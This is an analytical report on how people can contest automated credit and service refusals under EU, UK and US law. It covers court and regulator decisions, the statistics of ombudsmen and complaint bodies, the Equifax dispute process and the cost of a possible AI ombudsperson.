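### An energy contract refused within a minute

The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the Austrian data protection authority, has since applied both judgments to an energy supplier's refusal of a customer. In October 2023 a man's agent applied for electricity and gas from the supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft. Within a minute the man received one email welcoming him as a customer and another cancelling the contract because of his creditworthiness. The supplier had obtained a risk score from the credit agency KSV1870. He said the score was 403, and a later letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically refused anyone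 with 400 or more.

Both companies denied that Article 22 applied. KSV1870 said it only provided information. The supplier said the refusal had not seriously affected him because he had found energy elsewhere. The authority disagreed with both, reasoning that energy for the home is a basic need, that he had ended up with a more expensive contract, and that the score had been the main, if not the only, reason for the refusal.

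The authority nevertheless found the supplier's automated refusal lawful because it was necessary for entering into a contract. The supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. Spending 30 minutes on each would take staff at least 3,000 hours a month, or the work of roughly 18 full-time employees, which the authority considered unreasonable. It also thought that asking new customers to pay in advance would harm the supplier's ability to compete.

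The calculation assumes that staff would examine every application. Staff could instead examine only the applications that the software would refuse, and let it accept the rest. If it refused one in ten, a hypothetical figure, the work would fall to 300 hours a month, or about two employees. The authority's approach also makes the exception easiest to use for the companies that refuse the most people.

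KSV1870 could not use the same exception because it had no contract with the man and was not seeking one. He had not consented, and no law authorised the scoring. The authority therefore prohibited the agency from calculating such scores from his data for automated decisions without his consent. The authority also found that both companies had failed to tell him about the automated decision, and gave them four weeks to explain it properly.

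After the man threatened to sue over false or incomplete data, KSV1870 checked his score by hand and improved it. The published decision blacks out the new score, so it is unclear whether he would have passed the supplier's cut-off. The supplier offered him a different and less favourable tariff on 10 January 2024, 12 weeks after the refusal, but he had already signed with a competitor.

The authority found that this satisfied the safeguards in Article 22, because he had been able to put his case and had received an offer in response. It did not blame the supplier for the offer coming too late to be useful to him. He may well have caused some of the delay himself, since he did not formally ask the supplier for information until mid-December. But the refusal had directed him to KSV1870 with any questions, and the supplier's privacy notice did not mention automated decisions, so he may have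 been slow to act because nobody had told him about his right.

noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented the man, said that the decision was not final and that it expected the companies to appeal. The prohibition covers only his data. The decision's reasoning would apply to many other people with a KSV1870 score, but each might have to bring a complaint unless the agency changed its practice for everyone.

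### Fines in Berlin and Hamburg

Two German authorities have fined financial companies for automatically rejecting credit card applications and then failing to explain why. The Berlin data protection commissioner (BlnBDI) imposed the first fine, of €300,000, and reported it in *Computer sagt Nein* (2023). The commissioner did not name the bank, but Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies it in the entry *Deutsche Kreditbank*.

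*German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, published in English by Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP), gives a fuller account. The bank's online form asked about income, occupation and personal details. An algorithm combined the answers with data from outside sources and rejected a customer who had a good credit score and a high regular income. The customer doubted the result, but the bank would not give an understandable reason. The commissioner found that the bank had breached the duty of transparency, the right to an explanation and the safeguards in Article 22. In setting the fine, the office considered the bank's high turnover and the fact that it had intentionally designed its application and information process this way.

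In *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), the Hamburg commissioner announced a €492,000 fine against a company that had not adequately answered several customers who asked why it had refused them cards. The customers had good credit, and the refusals were automated. The company accepted the fine, which was reduced considerably because it worked hard to improve its process during the investigation.

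These were large fines by the two offices' standards. The Berlin fine was more than half of the €549,410 that the office imposed on private organisations in 2023, and the Hamburg fine was nearly two-thirds of that office's total for the first nine months of 2025. Both fines were for failing to explain the reasons for a refusal. Neither authority reported checking whether the refusals were right, or that any customer had received a card or compensation. An applicant who wants the decision changed still has to persuade the bank.

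The fines also don't show how often people use Article 22. The Berlin office received 5,537 complaints and requests for advice in 2023, according to BlnBDI's *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024), but this total is not broken down by GDPR article. Even a breakdown would not show how many people request human intervention, because they send those requests to the lender and may never contact a regulator. Only the lenders could supply figures for uptake and the reversal rate, and the GDPR does not require them to publish any.

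### Whether an explanation is enough

Regulators and judges have focused mostly on explanations because they assume that someone who understands a decision can contest it. Freiesleben and colleagues have proved that common explanation methods reveal only that the model errs on some similar case, which challenges this assumption. Their proof applies to the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested for CK.

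Suppose that Dun & Bradstreet told CK she would have passed if she had lived at her address for four years instead of three. She might reasonably think that one year should make no difference. If she is right, one of the company's two answers must be wrong, but it could be the hypothetical acceptance at four years. CK would have found a fault in the model without showing that it should have accepted her.

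An explanation can help when the data are false, because it can identify the entry that led the lender to refuse the loan. But the applicant needs to see the data to find out that the entry is false, and the CJEU treats access to the data as a separate right that comes with the right to an explanation.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to better evidence. The right to state one's view could oblige a lender to consider facts that its model left out. The right to an explanation, read generously, could include testing how other inputs would change the result, and even learning whether equally good models would give the applicant different results. They base this last point on the GDPR's preamble, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures that minimise errors.

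The last of these seems the hardest to defend. A duty to build a model carefully is not obviously a duty to tell applicants what other models would have decided. In CK's case the CJEU required an account of the procedure the company "actually applied", and models the lender never used are not part of that procedure. There is also a practical objection, which the researchers acknowledge. Lenders would have to train several models, reveal more about their systems and read whatever evidence applicants sent. The researchers reply that the right to contest may be meaningless without such evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

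The purpose of an explanation also matters. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should lead a lender, by its own standards, to reverse its decision. An applicant does not need such evidence to request human intervention under Article 22. A strange explanation may prompt a conscientious reviewer to look more closely, even though it proves nothing. In the KSV1870 case, the man obtained a manual check and a better score before anyone had given him an adequate explanation.

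An explanation can also expose a decision that is accurate but unlawful. The expert in CK's case mentioned date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data the company might have used. If an explanation showed that being a woman had lowered her score, CK could allege discrimination without showing that the prediction was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such objections aside.

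Their conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form. An explanation alone rarely proves that a refusal was mistaken, unless it reveals false data or an unlawful factor. Otherwise, the result depends on how seriously the lender's own employee takes weak evidence of a mistake. The researchers assume that the lender and the applicant both want the correct answer, and do not say who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

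### Newer rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 lets consumers ask for human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The directive drops the word "solely", so this right applies even if staff also took part. The lender must then explain the assessment, listen to the consumer's view and, on request, review both the assessment and the decision. If it refuses credit after an automated assessment, it must also tell applicants that they can have a human assess them and how to contest the result. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and its rules apply from 20 November 2026.

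For ordinary consumer loans, this makes it largely irrelevant that the clerk had 96 seconds. The lender still conducts the review itself, and the directive does not cover contracts for continuing services that customers pay for in instalments. This probably excludes CK's phone contract and the Austrian energy contract, so customers with such contracts would still depend on Article 22.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, but not to a review. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness, even if the decision is not solely automated. The person can ask the deployer for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides for one. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86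 is separate from those duties but relies on the same high-risk category, so borrowers may not be able to use it before then.

Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, to rewrite the prohibition as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposed text, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it instead. Unsere Wasserkraft would then not have to argue about whether two employees could have checked its refusals. The proposal keeps the right to human intervention. It is separate from the legislation that postponed the AI Act's duties, and the European Parliament and the Council must still agree to it.

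The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to refuse a loan automatically, though tighter restrictions still apply if it uses sensitive data. It must give applicants information about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

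The British text is clearer than the European one about token human involvement. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and the lender must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A clerk who confirms 300 refusals a day would probably not meet the test in the Information Commissioner's draft guidance. But Article 22D lets a minister define meaningful involvement by regulation, so a future government could loosen the test without a new act of Parliament.

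Neither CJEU judgment binds British courts, because both came after the UK had left the EU. A British credit agency can therefore still argue, as SCHUFA did, that it only supplies a number and that the lender makes the decision.

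## Two British complaint bodies: the Financial Ombudsman Service and the Information Commissioner

In Britain, someone refused a loan by a computer can complain free of charge to two public bodies, which offer very different help. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles individual disputes between customers and financial firms. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, including the right to human intervention in Articles 22A to 22D. The loan applicant from the earlier example, who scored 150 against a cut-off of 160 because of a stranger's debt, could use both.

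### The refusal at the Financial Ombudsman Service

As in other British consumer schemes, the applicant must complain to the lender first. If the lender rejects the complaint or eight weeks pass, the applicant can take it to the Service online or by phone. The consumer organisation Which? advises that nobody needs a solicitor or a claims management company to do this, and that either is likely to charge.

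An investigator then collects evidence from both sides and gives an initial assessment. For our applicant, the evidence would include the application, the score, the credit file and anything showing that the debt belongs to someone else. If either side disagrees with the assessment, an ombudsman makes the final decision.

That decision binds the lender if the applicant accepts it. An applicant who rejects it can still go to court, according to the online encyclopedia article *Financial Ombudsman Service*. The lender can seek judicial review. The British Bankers' Association did so in 2011 over complaints about payment protection insurance, and the High Court rejected the challenge.

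The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances of the case, not only whether the lender broke the law. A lender that applied its scorecard correctly may still have been unfair if it ignored proof that the debt was not the applicant's. But an ombudsman is unlikely to order the lender to make the loan, because lenders choose their own cut-offs. The ombudsman is more likely to tell the lender to reassess the application using the corrected file, which would score 180, and to pay some compensation for the trouble.

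The government wants to narrow the test to stop the Service acting as a "quasi-regulator", according to HM Treasury's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026). Under a government bill introduced in May 2026, the Service would have to find that a firm acted fairly if it met the relevant Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules as the FCA intended them. If a rule was ambiguous, the Service would have to ask the FCA what the rule meant.

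This would make decisions more predictable for lenders. But our applicant could lose a complaint about a refusal that everyone agrees was a mistake, if the lender had made all the checks the rules require. It is hard to say how often this would happen, because the FCA's rules include broad principles, such as the Consumer Duty, that leave a lot of room for interpretation.

### Waiting times, results and fees

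The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) records 214,872 new cases and 224,261 resolved cases. Excluding motor finance complaints, the Service resolved 46% of cases within three months and 77% within six. The other 23% took more than six months, not counting the time the firm had already spent on the complaint.

The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 30% of complaints, down from 34% a year earlier, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. "Upheld" means that the outcome changed in the complainant's favour, so this is close to a reversal rate. However, it covers all kinds of complaints, from insurance claims to bank fraud, and the headline figures have no category for refused loans. They do include 24,975 complaints about irresponsible or unaffordable lending, but those customers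 usually complain that they were given a loan.

Uptake is just as hard to calculate without knowing how many refusals people could have complained about. Awareness is easier to measure, and in 2025/26, 54% of the public recognised the Service's name from a list.

Parliament designed the Service for individual disputes, and the Service has struggled with a practice that affected many people at once. Tens of thousands of customers complained about the commission lenders had paid car dealers for arranging finance. The FCA paused the handling of some of these complaints in January 2024, the courts took up the legal questions, and the FCA published its final compensation scheme only in March 2026. At the end of that month the Service had 92,956 cases that it could not progress, most of them about motor finance. A faulty scorecard at several large lenders might well cause a similar backlog.

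The Service can also report a firm to a regulator. It made 34 formal referrals about conduct in 2025/26, 18 of which concerned financial firms that customers had complained about. That is very few compared with the 224,261 cases it resolved, but it excludes the data and insight that the Service regularly shares with the FCA.

Financial firms pay for most of the Financial Ombudsman Service's work. *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget* sets the fee at £680 a case, after an annual allowance of £2,000, and the main levy on the industry at £86 million. When a customer complains without a paid representative, the firm owes the same fee whether it wins or loses. A lender arguing over £300 therefore has a good reason to settle, at least once it has used up its allowance.

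In 2025/26 the Service charged firms a case fee of £650, but the average case cost £1,174. Each firm also got three free cases, and seven in ten firms that customers complained about paid no case fees. The levy made up much of the difference, but the Service still ran a deficit of £53.4 million.

Since April 2025 the Service has also charged claims companies and other professional representatives, who had brought half of all cases the year before. Their share had fallen to 3% by April to June 2026, according to the Service's *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27*. Customers who complain for themselves keep any compensation in full.

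Overall demand is nevertheless rising again. The Service received 110,500 complaints from April to September 2026, 74,900 of them about banking and credit, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026). LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman* reports that the Service now expects 228,600 complaints for the full year, 15% above its budget. It is planning for 273,100 new complaints in 2027-28 and aims to resolve 290,000, including 50,000 about motor finance.

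The Service is also becoming more selective. Since October 2026, new rules have let it dismiss cases that would be better resolved elsewhere or that another body is already investigating. Our applicant might therefore be wise to check with the Service before taking the same refusal to the ICO.

### The same refusal at the Information Commissioner

The applicant could complain to the ICO that the lender broke data protection law, for example by holding inaccurate data, failing to give information about an automated decision, or ignoring a request for human intervention. The ICO would not decide whether the lender should have approved the loan.

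The Information Commissioner must investigate such a complaint only "to the extent appropriate", which allows a good deal of freedom. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner's Office* describes a new framework for using that freedom. Staff review each complaint against set criteria, then either give an outcome straight away or investigate further. The aim is to concentrate on the most serious problems, which may not seem to include a single false debt on one person's credit file.

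If the ICO agrees with the applicant, it will probably advise the lender. Decision Marketing's *Complaints to the ICO soar as performance takes a hit* reports that the ICO issued 36,196 outcomes with advice and recommendations on handling information better in 2024/25. The applicant could show such an outcome to the lender, and a sensible lender would correct the file. But the ICO cannot award compensation, so an applicant who wanted money and could not agree a sum with the lender would have to sue.

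The ICO received 76,743 data protection complaints in 2025/26, 81% more than the 42,315 it received the year before, according to its *Performance overview*. The office was falling behind even before this increase. In *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, the legal scholar David Erdos (2025) notes that the share of complaints with no response within the expected 90 days rose from 15.2% to 70% in one year. The number waiting at the end of the year rose from 9,168 to 15,810.

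| | Financial Ombudsman Service | Information Commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Was the firm's treatment of the customer fair and reasonable? | Did the organisation follow data protection law? |
| New complaints, 2025/26 | 214,872 | 76,743 |
| Results | Upheld 30% in 2025/26 | 36,196 outcomes with advice and recommendations in 2024/25 |
| Time | Resolved 77% within six months in 2025/26, excluding motor finance | No response within 90 days for 70% in 2024/25 |
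| What our applicant might get | A new assessment and compensation, binding on the lender | An opinion, and advice to the lender |

The Financial Ombudsman Service is clearly the better choice for someone refused a loan. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) matters more to people who have no ombudsman, such as a job applicant rejected by a screening tool, but the remedy it offers them is weaker.

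### The case for a data protection ombudsman

In *The ICO is swamped*, Davies raises the idea of moving individual complaints from the regulator to an independent Data Protection Ombudsman Service, citing the long waits and inconsistent outcomes that emerge from the ICO's own consultation on complaints. Davies cited a forecast of 55,000 complaints for 2026, but the total for the year to March was already well above that.

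An AI ombudsman makes sense because it would have a duty to decide each complaint, whereas a regulator with limited money should prioritise the cases that affect the most people. Parliament could also let the ombudsman award compensation, so that people would not have to go to court over a few hundred pounds.

But our applicant would have one ombudsman for the false data and another for the loan, and the two might disagree. The new ombudsman could also come to interpret the law differently from the regulator, and a similar worry led to the reform of the Financial Ombudsman Service. Most data protection complaints probably have nothing to do with automated decisions, so the new body would be an expensive way to help the people those decisions affect.

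The government rejected the idea on 3 December 2025. In *Data Protection*, the minister Ian Murray (2025) said the Data (Use and Access) Act would make organisations respond to data protection complaints themselves, so that fewer people went to the regulator too early. The ICO was also reviewing how it handled complaints. The government therefore had "no current plans" to consider an ombudsman. People unhappy with the ICO's service could go to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, but not to dispute the ICO's interpretation of the law.

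Under that last restriction, another ombudsman can criticise the ICO for taking a year to answer our applicant, but cannot help if the ICO answers promptly and gets the law wrong.

It is too soon to say whether making organisations answer complaints first will reduce the ICO's load, because its latest figures run only to March 2026, less than four months after the minister's reply. The office is also becoming an Information Commission with a board, a change that Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues describe in *The ICO at a turning point*. A board may improve how the regulator is run, but it does not by itself give complainants a right to a decision.

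### Few complaints about AI

In February 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) responded to the Mills Review, an FCA inquiry into the long-term effects of AI on retail finance. It said it was receiving "very few complaints" about firms' use of AI, although about three-quarters of UK financial firms were using it. In March its chief operating officer, Marc Harris (2026), wrote in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that complaint numbers "remain low".

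Customers may have little to complain about. The response describes firms using AI to sort and route customers' messages, and customers have no reason to complain when this gets their email to the right department sooner. Firms may also fix problems before a complaint reaches the Service.

The other explanation is that customers do not know software was involved. When a fraud system freezes an account, the customer sees only that it is locked and complains about that. Unless the bank mentions the software, neither the customer nor the investigator has much reason to treat the case as one about AI. New York's hiring law probably drew so few complaints for the same reason.

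The Service's requests to the FCA make this explanation more convincing. It asked the FCA to make clear that firms should give both the consumer and the Service a proper account of how AI had contributed to an outcome. It also wanted clearer expectations about record-keeping and how customers reach a human. The Service would have had little need to ask for this information if it routinely received it.

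So the low figure is poor evidence that there is little harm, though it doesn't suggest that there is much harm either. The Service could learn more at low cost by taking a random sample of 400 complaints about refused credit, closed accounts and blocked payments, and asking each firm whether software had made or recommended the decision. The resulting share would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The sample would still leave out people who never complained, but it would be better than a count of customers who happened to mention AI.

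### Complaints drafted with AI

AI has had a much more visible effect on how people complain. From a small sample, the Service estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. Some were clear and well organised, but others were very long, or cited laws and past decisions that do not exist, and caseworkers had to check them. The worst examples came from paid representatives, who sometimes answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing multiple errors.

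The Service does not estimate what this costs, but it describes how the cost arises. In some types of case, heavy use of AI has made people less willing to accept the investigator's view and led them to demand an ombudsman's decision. This adds a second, slower stage to cases that might have ended with the investigator. Data protection requests to the Service also rose from 667 to 946 in a year, and it thinks generative AI was one likely reason.

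The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, has better data on the use of AI in complaints. Its research combined an Ipsos survey of 2,196 adults with a review of 200 complaint files, at least half of them about buying and selling homes (Rose 2026, *LeO*). Of the 22% of adults who had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year, 54% had used AI to help. Of the complaint files, 51% showed signs of AI use.

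The figure from the files deserves some caution. The signs of AI use included heavy use of bold text, legal references that nobody could substantiate, and the lack of a clear request. Many angry people wrote complaints with all of these features before chatbots existed, and a carefully edited AI draft might have none of them.

Among people who used AI to help decide whether to complain, 47% said it had influenced them not to and 32% said it had influenced them to go ahead. The sample is small, since only about 260 people in the survey had used AI for a complaint at all, and the Legal Ombudsman does not know what advice they received. If chatbots mostly discourage hopeless complaints, they save everyone time and the reversal rate should rise, but any people with good cases who are discouraged lose their remedy without anyone noticing.

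Yet the Legal Ombudsman received 14,259 complaints in 2025/26, 37% more than the year before. This need not contradict the survey. A chatbot that discourages many people who were only vaguely considering a complaint can still raise the total if it also encourages some who would otherwise have given up. The Legal Ombudsman stresses that poor service ultimately drives demand.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, saw an even steeper rise, from 2,264 complaints in 2024 to 3,490 in 2025. The office attributes this partly to AI tools that recommend it to people looking for help. Inquiries rose much less, from 415 to 492. The office has been trying to reduce the number of complaints outside its mandate.

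Three-quarters of the AI users in the Legal Ombudsman's survey said that AI helped them understand the process and feel more confident. Both British ombudsmen report that it can help neurodivergent people and those who face language barriers. But among people who had made or considered a complaint, only 16% of over-55s had used AI, compared with 70% of under-35s, and users tended to be better educated and better paid.

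Complaint bodies are adapting their procedures. The Legal Ombudsman's *Data Subject Access Requests, complex complaints and AI* (2026) offers guidance to law firms, whose procedures are mostly designed for simple complaints with a few clear allegations. The Financial Ombudsman Service has published advice for consumers on using AI, and plans a registration stage to check that a complaint is ready before it reaches a caseworker. These checks should save time, provided they do not become another form that is too hard for the people who most need help.

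### What a new office might cost

The Service's accounts make it possible to estimate the size of an AI ombudsperson, the idea that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the government to explore. In 2025/26 the Service had the equivalent of 1,572 full-time investigators. Dividing the 224,261 resolved cases among them gives about 143 each. Then

investigators needed = complaints a year ÷ 143, and annual cost = complaints a year × cost per case.

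The number of complaints is difficult to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that organisations with no ombudsman of their own make ten million adverse decisions a year with the help of software. The office would get 5,000 cases if one person in 2,000 complained, and 50,000 if one in 200 did. The first figure is about a third of the Legal Ombudsman's intake and the second about two-thirds of the ICO's, so neither is implausible.

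| | Low scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints a year | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Investigators | 35 | 350 |
| Annual cost at £1,174 a case | £5.9 million | £58.7 million |
| Annual cost at £2,439 a case | £12.2 million | £122 million |

The higher unit cost is the Legal Ombudsman's, as reported in Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman*. A new office's unit cost would probably be closer to that figure, at least at first. The Financial Ombudsman Service spreads its overheads over a huge number of cases, many of them alike, and some end early because the complainant withdraws or gives up. An AI ombudsperson would spread its overheads over fewer cases, and would sometimes have to test the software as well as read the file.

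Even the low scenario would cost between a third and three-quarters of the equality regulator's £17.1 million budget. A fee of £680 a case would cover 58% of the cost if each case cost as much as one at the Service, and 28% if it cost as much as one at the Legal Ombudsman. Taxes or a levy would have to cover the rest.

A high number of complaints would be harder to handle if the office had not planned for it. If it hired 35 investigators and received 50,000 complaints, it would end its first year with 45,000 unresolved cases, which would take the same staff nine years to clear. The Financial Ombudsman Service copes with swings in demand partly by using temporary staff, who made up about a third of its investigators in 2025/26. A new office could do the same for routine cases, but people who can test a face recognition system would be harder to hire at short notice.

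## Disputing a credit report in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Financial Ombudsman Service. Someone refused a loan there relies mainly on two federal laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to give reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people dispute entries in their credit reports, and it created the oldest large recourse scheme in consumer credit. Both laws apply whether a person or a computer refused the loan, so the applicant does not have to find out how much a person was involved.

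### What the lender must tell the applicant

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It cannot just say that the applicant scored below the cut-off. Our applicant, who scored 150 and needed 160, might get a letter listing "collection account on credit report" as a reason. The lender would not have to say that the score would have been 180 without that account.

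A lender that relied on a credit report must also say so. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, testified to a Senate committee that this notice tells applicants they can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. Our applicant would therefore soon see the stranger's debt. CK, the Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract, spent more than five years in legal proceedings without learning as much about the decision to refuse her.

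Reasons are harder to give when a complex model made the decision. In guidance from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, said that a model's complexity did not excuse lenders from giving reasons, and that they could not pick a vague reason from a standard list if the real one was more specific. The CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Act and its regulation, but a lender may worry less about giving vague reasons when the regulator brings few cases.

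### From a letter to a two-digit code

Suppose our applicant writes to Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, with proof that the debt belongs to someone else. Equifax must investigate for free, normally within 30 days, or 45 if the applicant sends more information during that time. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), which Equifax accepted without admitting the findings, describes how the company handled such letters.

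An Equifax agent first reduced a consumer's dispute letter to one or two numeric codes, such as the code for an account that does not belong to the consumer. Equifax's procedures encouraged agents to use a small set of common codes. Consumers who filed disputes online chose from a menu that covered less than a quarter of the codes. Equifax could add a short description, but it was sometimes cryptic or garbled.

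Equifax then sent the codes, with any documents, to the debt collector that had reported the debt, using e-OSCAR, an electronic system that Equifax owns jointly with three other companies. The collector replied with a two-digit code indicating whether the entry was accurate or needed to be changed or deleted. It had no way to explain what it had checked. In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the reply without any review, even if the consumer's documents contradicted it.

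A dispute can therefore be closed by the deadline without anyone examining new evidence. Suppose the collector attached the debt to our applicant because the names matched. When the dispute arrives, the collector's employee compares the entry with the collector's own record. The two agree because the entry came from that record. The collector then confirms the debt and Equifax leaves it on the file, without anyone checking who borrowed the money.

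The law requires credit bureaus to consider all relevant information that consumers send. But according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Equifax's agents did not review most of the documents that consumers uploaded. Equifax also rejected credible documents for reasons such as showing only part of an account number, and did not publish its criteria.

Limited staffing helps explain why the bureaus rely on codes. ProPublica (2026), a news organisation, reports that TransUnion, another of the three bureaus, had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items in 2021. If each worker put in 2,000 hours that year and the team looked at every item, they had about 32 seconds per item. The hypothetical bank clerk who confirmed 300 refusals a day had three times as long for each refusal. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

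If the dispute succeeds, Equifax deletes the debt and our applicant can expect to score 180 next time. But the lender does not have to reconsider its refusal, so the applicant has to apply again.

If a dispute fails, the applicant can dispute the entry again, but this may not help. Equifax presumed that a third dispute about the same item within 90 days was frivolous unless it contained new information. It had no adequate way to check whether the person was disputing the item again because Equifax had got the earlier answer wrong. In some letters, Equifax told people that it had both verified an item as accurate and deleted it.

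Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, spent nearly a year trying to remove her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan from her credit report, ProPublica reports. The error had cut her credit score by roughly 85 points. She disputed it twice with the credit bureaus and then complained through the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. She tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager that said she was not responsible. TransUnion sent a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her.

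### The Federal Trade Commission's accuracy study

In December 2012 the FTC sent Congress the results of a study of 1,001 people's credit reports. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) also describes the study's method and results. The researchers invited people from a random sample of 174,680 consumers and sent proportionally more invitations to those with low credit scores, who were less likely to respond and more likely to have errors in their reports.

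Each participant reviewed their reports from all three bureaus by phone with a researcher. If a participant found an error that could affect their score, the researcher drafted a dispute letter for them to sign and mail. At least eight weeks later, the team obtained new reports, and the scoring company FICO calculated how any changes affected the score.

| Result | People | Share of participants |
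|---|---|---|
| Alleged an error that could affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had their score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category | 52 | 5% |

The reversal rate was high, with 206 of the 262 people who alleged errors getting at least one change. But only 97 people, or 37% of those who alleged errors, got every change they requested, while the other 109 got only some. Most score changes were under 20 points, though a small change can matter to someone near a cut-off.

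The study counted an error as confirmed when a bureau changed the report, which is an imperfect test. A bureau must delete an entry it cannot verify in time, even if the entry is true. It may also keep a false entry because the lender or debt collector repeats the mistake. The researchers helped people find errors and write letters, which probably led to more disputes, and perhaps better ones, than people would have made alone.

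Few people seem to dispute errors without such help. PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, an industry press release, cites a 2012 CFPB finding that between 1.3% and 3.9% of consumers file a dispute. Even if all of them had errors like those in the study, they would make up at most about 15% of people with such errors. This comparison is rough because the two figures may cover different periods.

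In its 2015 follow-up, the FTC interviewed 121 people whose disputes had left at least one item unchanged. Thirty-seven of them now accepted that the original information was right. The other 84 still thought something was wrong, but half of them planned to give up. The most common reasons were that the error did not seem important or that they had lost interest, followed by lack of time. Of the 121, 49 said they had never received a notice that the item would stay. These answers relied on people's memories of events up to a year earlier.

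The researchers also found that deleted entries came back for only two of 202 people. The CFPB later found that Equifax's safeguards could still fail because its software might not recognise a debt when a new owner reported it.

Much has changed since the FTC's study. In 2013 the industry began sending consumers' documents to lenders electronically, which should have improved the checks. The study's figures therefore don't measure how accurate reports are today or how well the bureaus now handle disputes.

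### Millions of complaints

A consumer dissatisfied with a credit bureau can complain through the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and requires a response. The CFPB usually does not decide who is right, so its role is more limited than an ombudsperson's.

The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 352,400 in 2019, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 5.8 million of them concerned credit reports and similar reports, such as background checks. These are counts of complaints rather than people, since one person can complain about up to four companies in one session. Consumers send even more disputes directly to the credit bureaus. Equifax alone handled about 765,000 a month, or more than nine million a year.

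Complaints to the CFPB are still rising. FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026) describes a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The CFPB sent companies almost 5.4 million complaints from January to September 2026, about as many as the GAO counted for all of 2025.

Companies reported giving non-monetary relief, such as correcting a report, in 40% of the credit reporting complaints they received in 2025. They gave an explanation without relief in 51%, and most of the rest got an administrative response. The companies choose these labels themselves. The 40% figure combines bureaus with very different results. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in summer 2025 and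 had roughly halved by October, while Equifax's showed no similar decline.

By mid-2025, all three bureaus were also taking more than 50 days on average to respond, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025).

### The industry's reply

The credit bureaus blame much of the increase in disputes on credit-repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. These firms can file in bulk at little cost, and a bureau must delete any entry it cannot verify in time. National Law Review's *Podcast Release* reports that the president of the Consumer Data Industry Association, the bureaus' trade association, has also raised concerns about AI-assisted disputes. The CFPB agrees that credit-repair firms, social media influencers and AI agents have contributed to the increase.

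An increase in weak complaints lowers the reversal rate even if credit reports are as inaccurate as before. That could explain some of the decline at Experian and TransUnion, but it does not explain why Equifax's rate held up, because many people send the same complaint to all three bureaus. ProPublica describes a Texan who complained to each bureau about a fraudulent account and got relief only from Equifax, which had just agreed to improve its handling of disputes under the CFPB's order. TransUnion says it now redirects third-party complaints without enough documentation to an internal channel, where it may still fix some of the errors. Those results are not public.

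Experian argued in 2025 that the vast majority of recent complaints were illegitimate. Yet companies cited suspected fraud or unauthorised third parties to return only about 9% of the complaints they received that year, and one bureau made more than 90% of the fraud returns. Companies may have missed many bulk complaints, but the CFPB and a House subcommittee had earlier found that the bureaus' filters also rejected genuine ones. The GAO could not verify the CFPB's concerns about misuse, and the CFPB declined to answer the GAO's questions about the reliability of the data.

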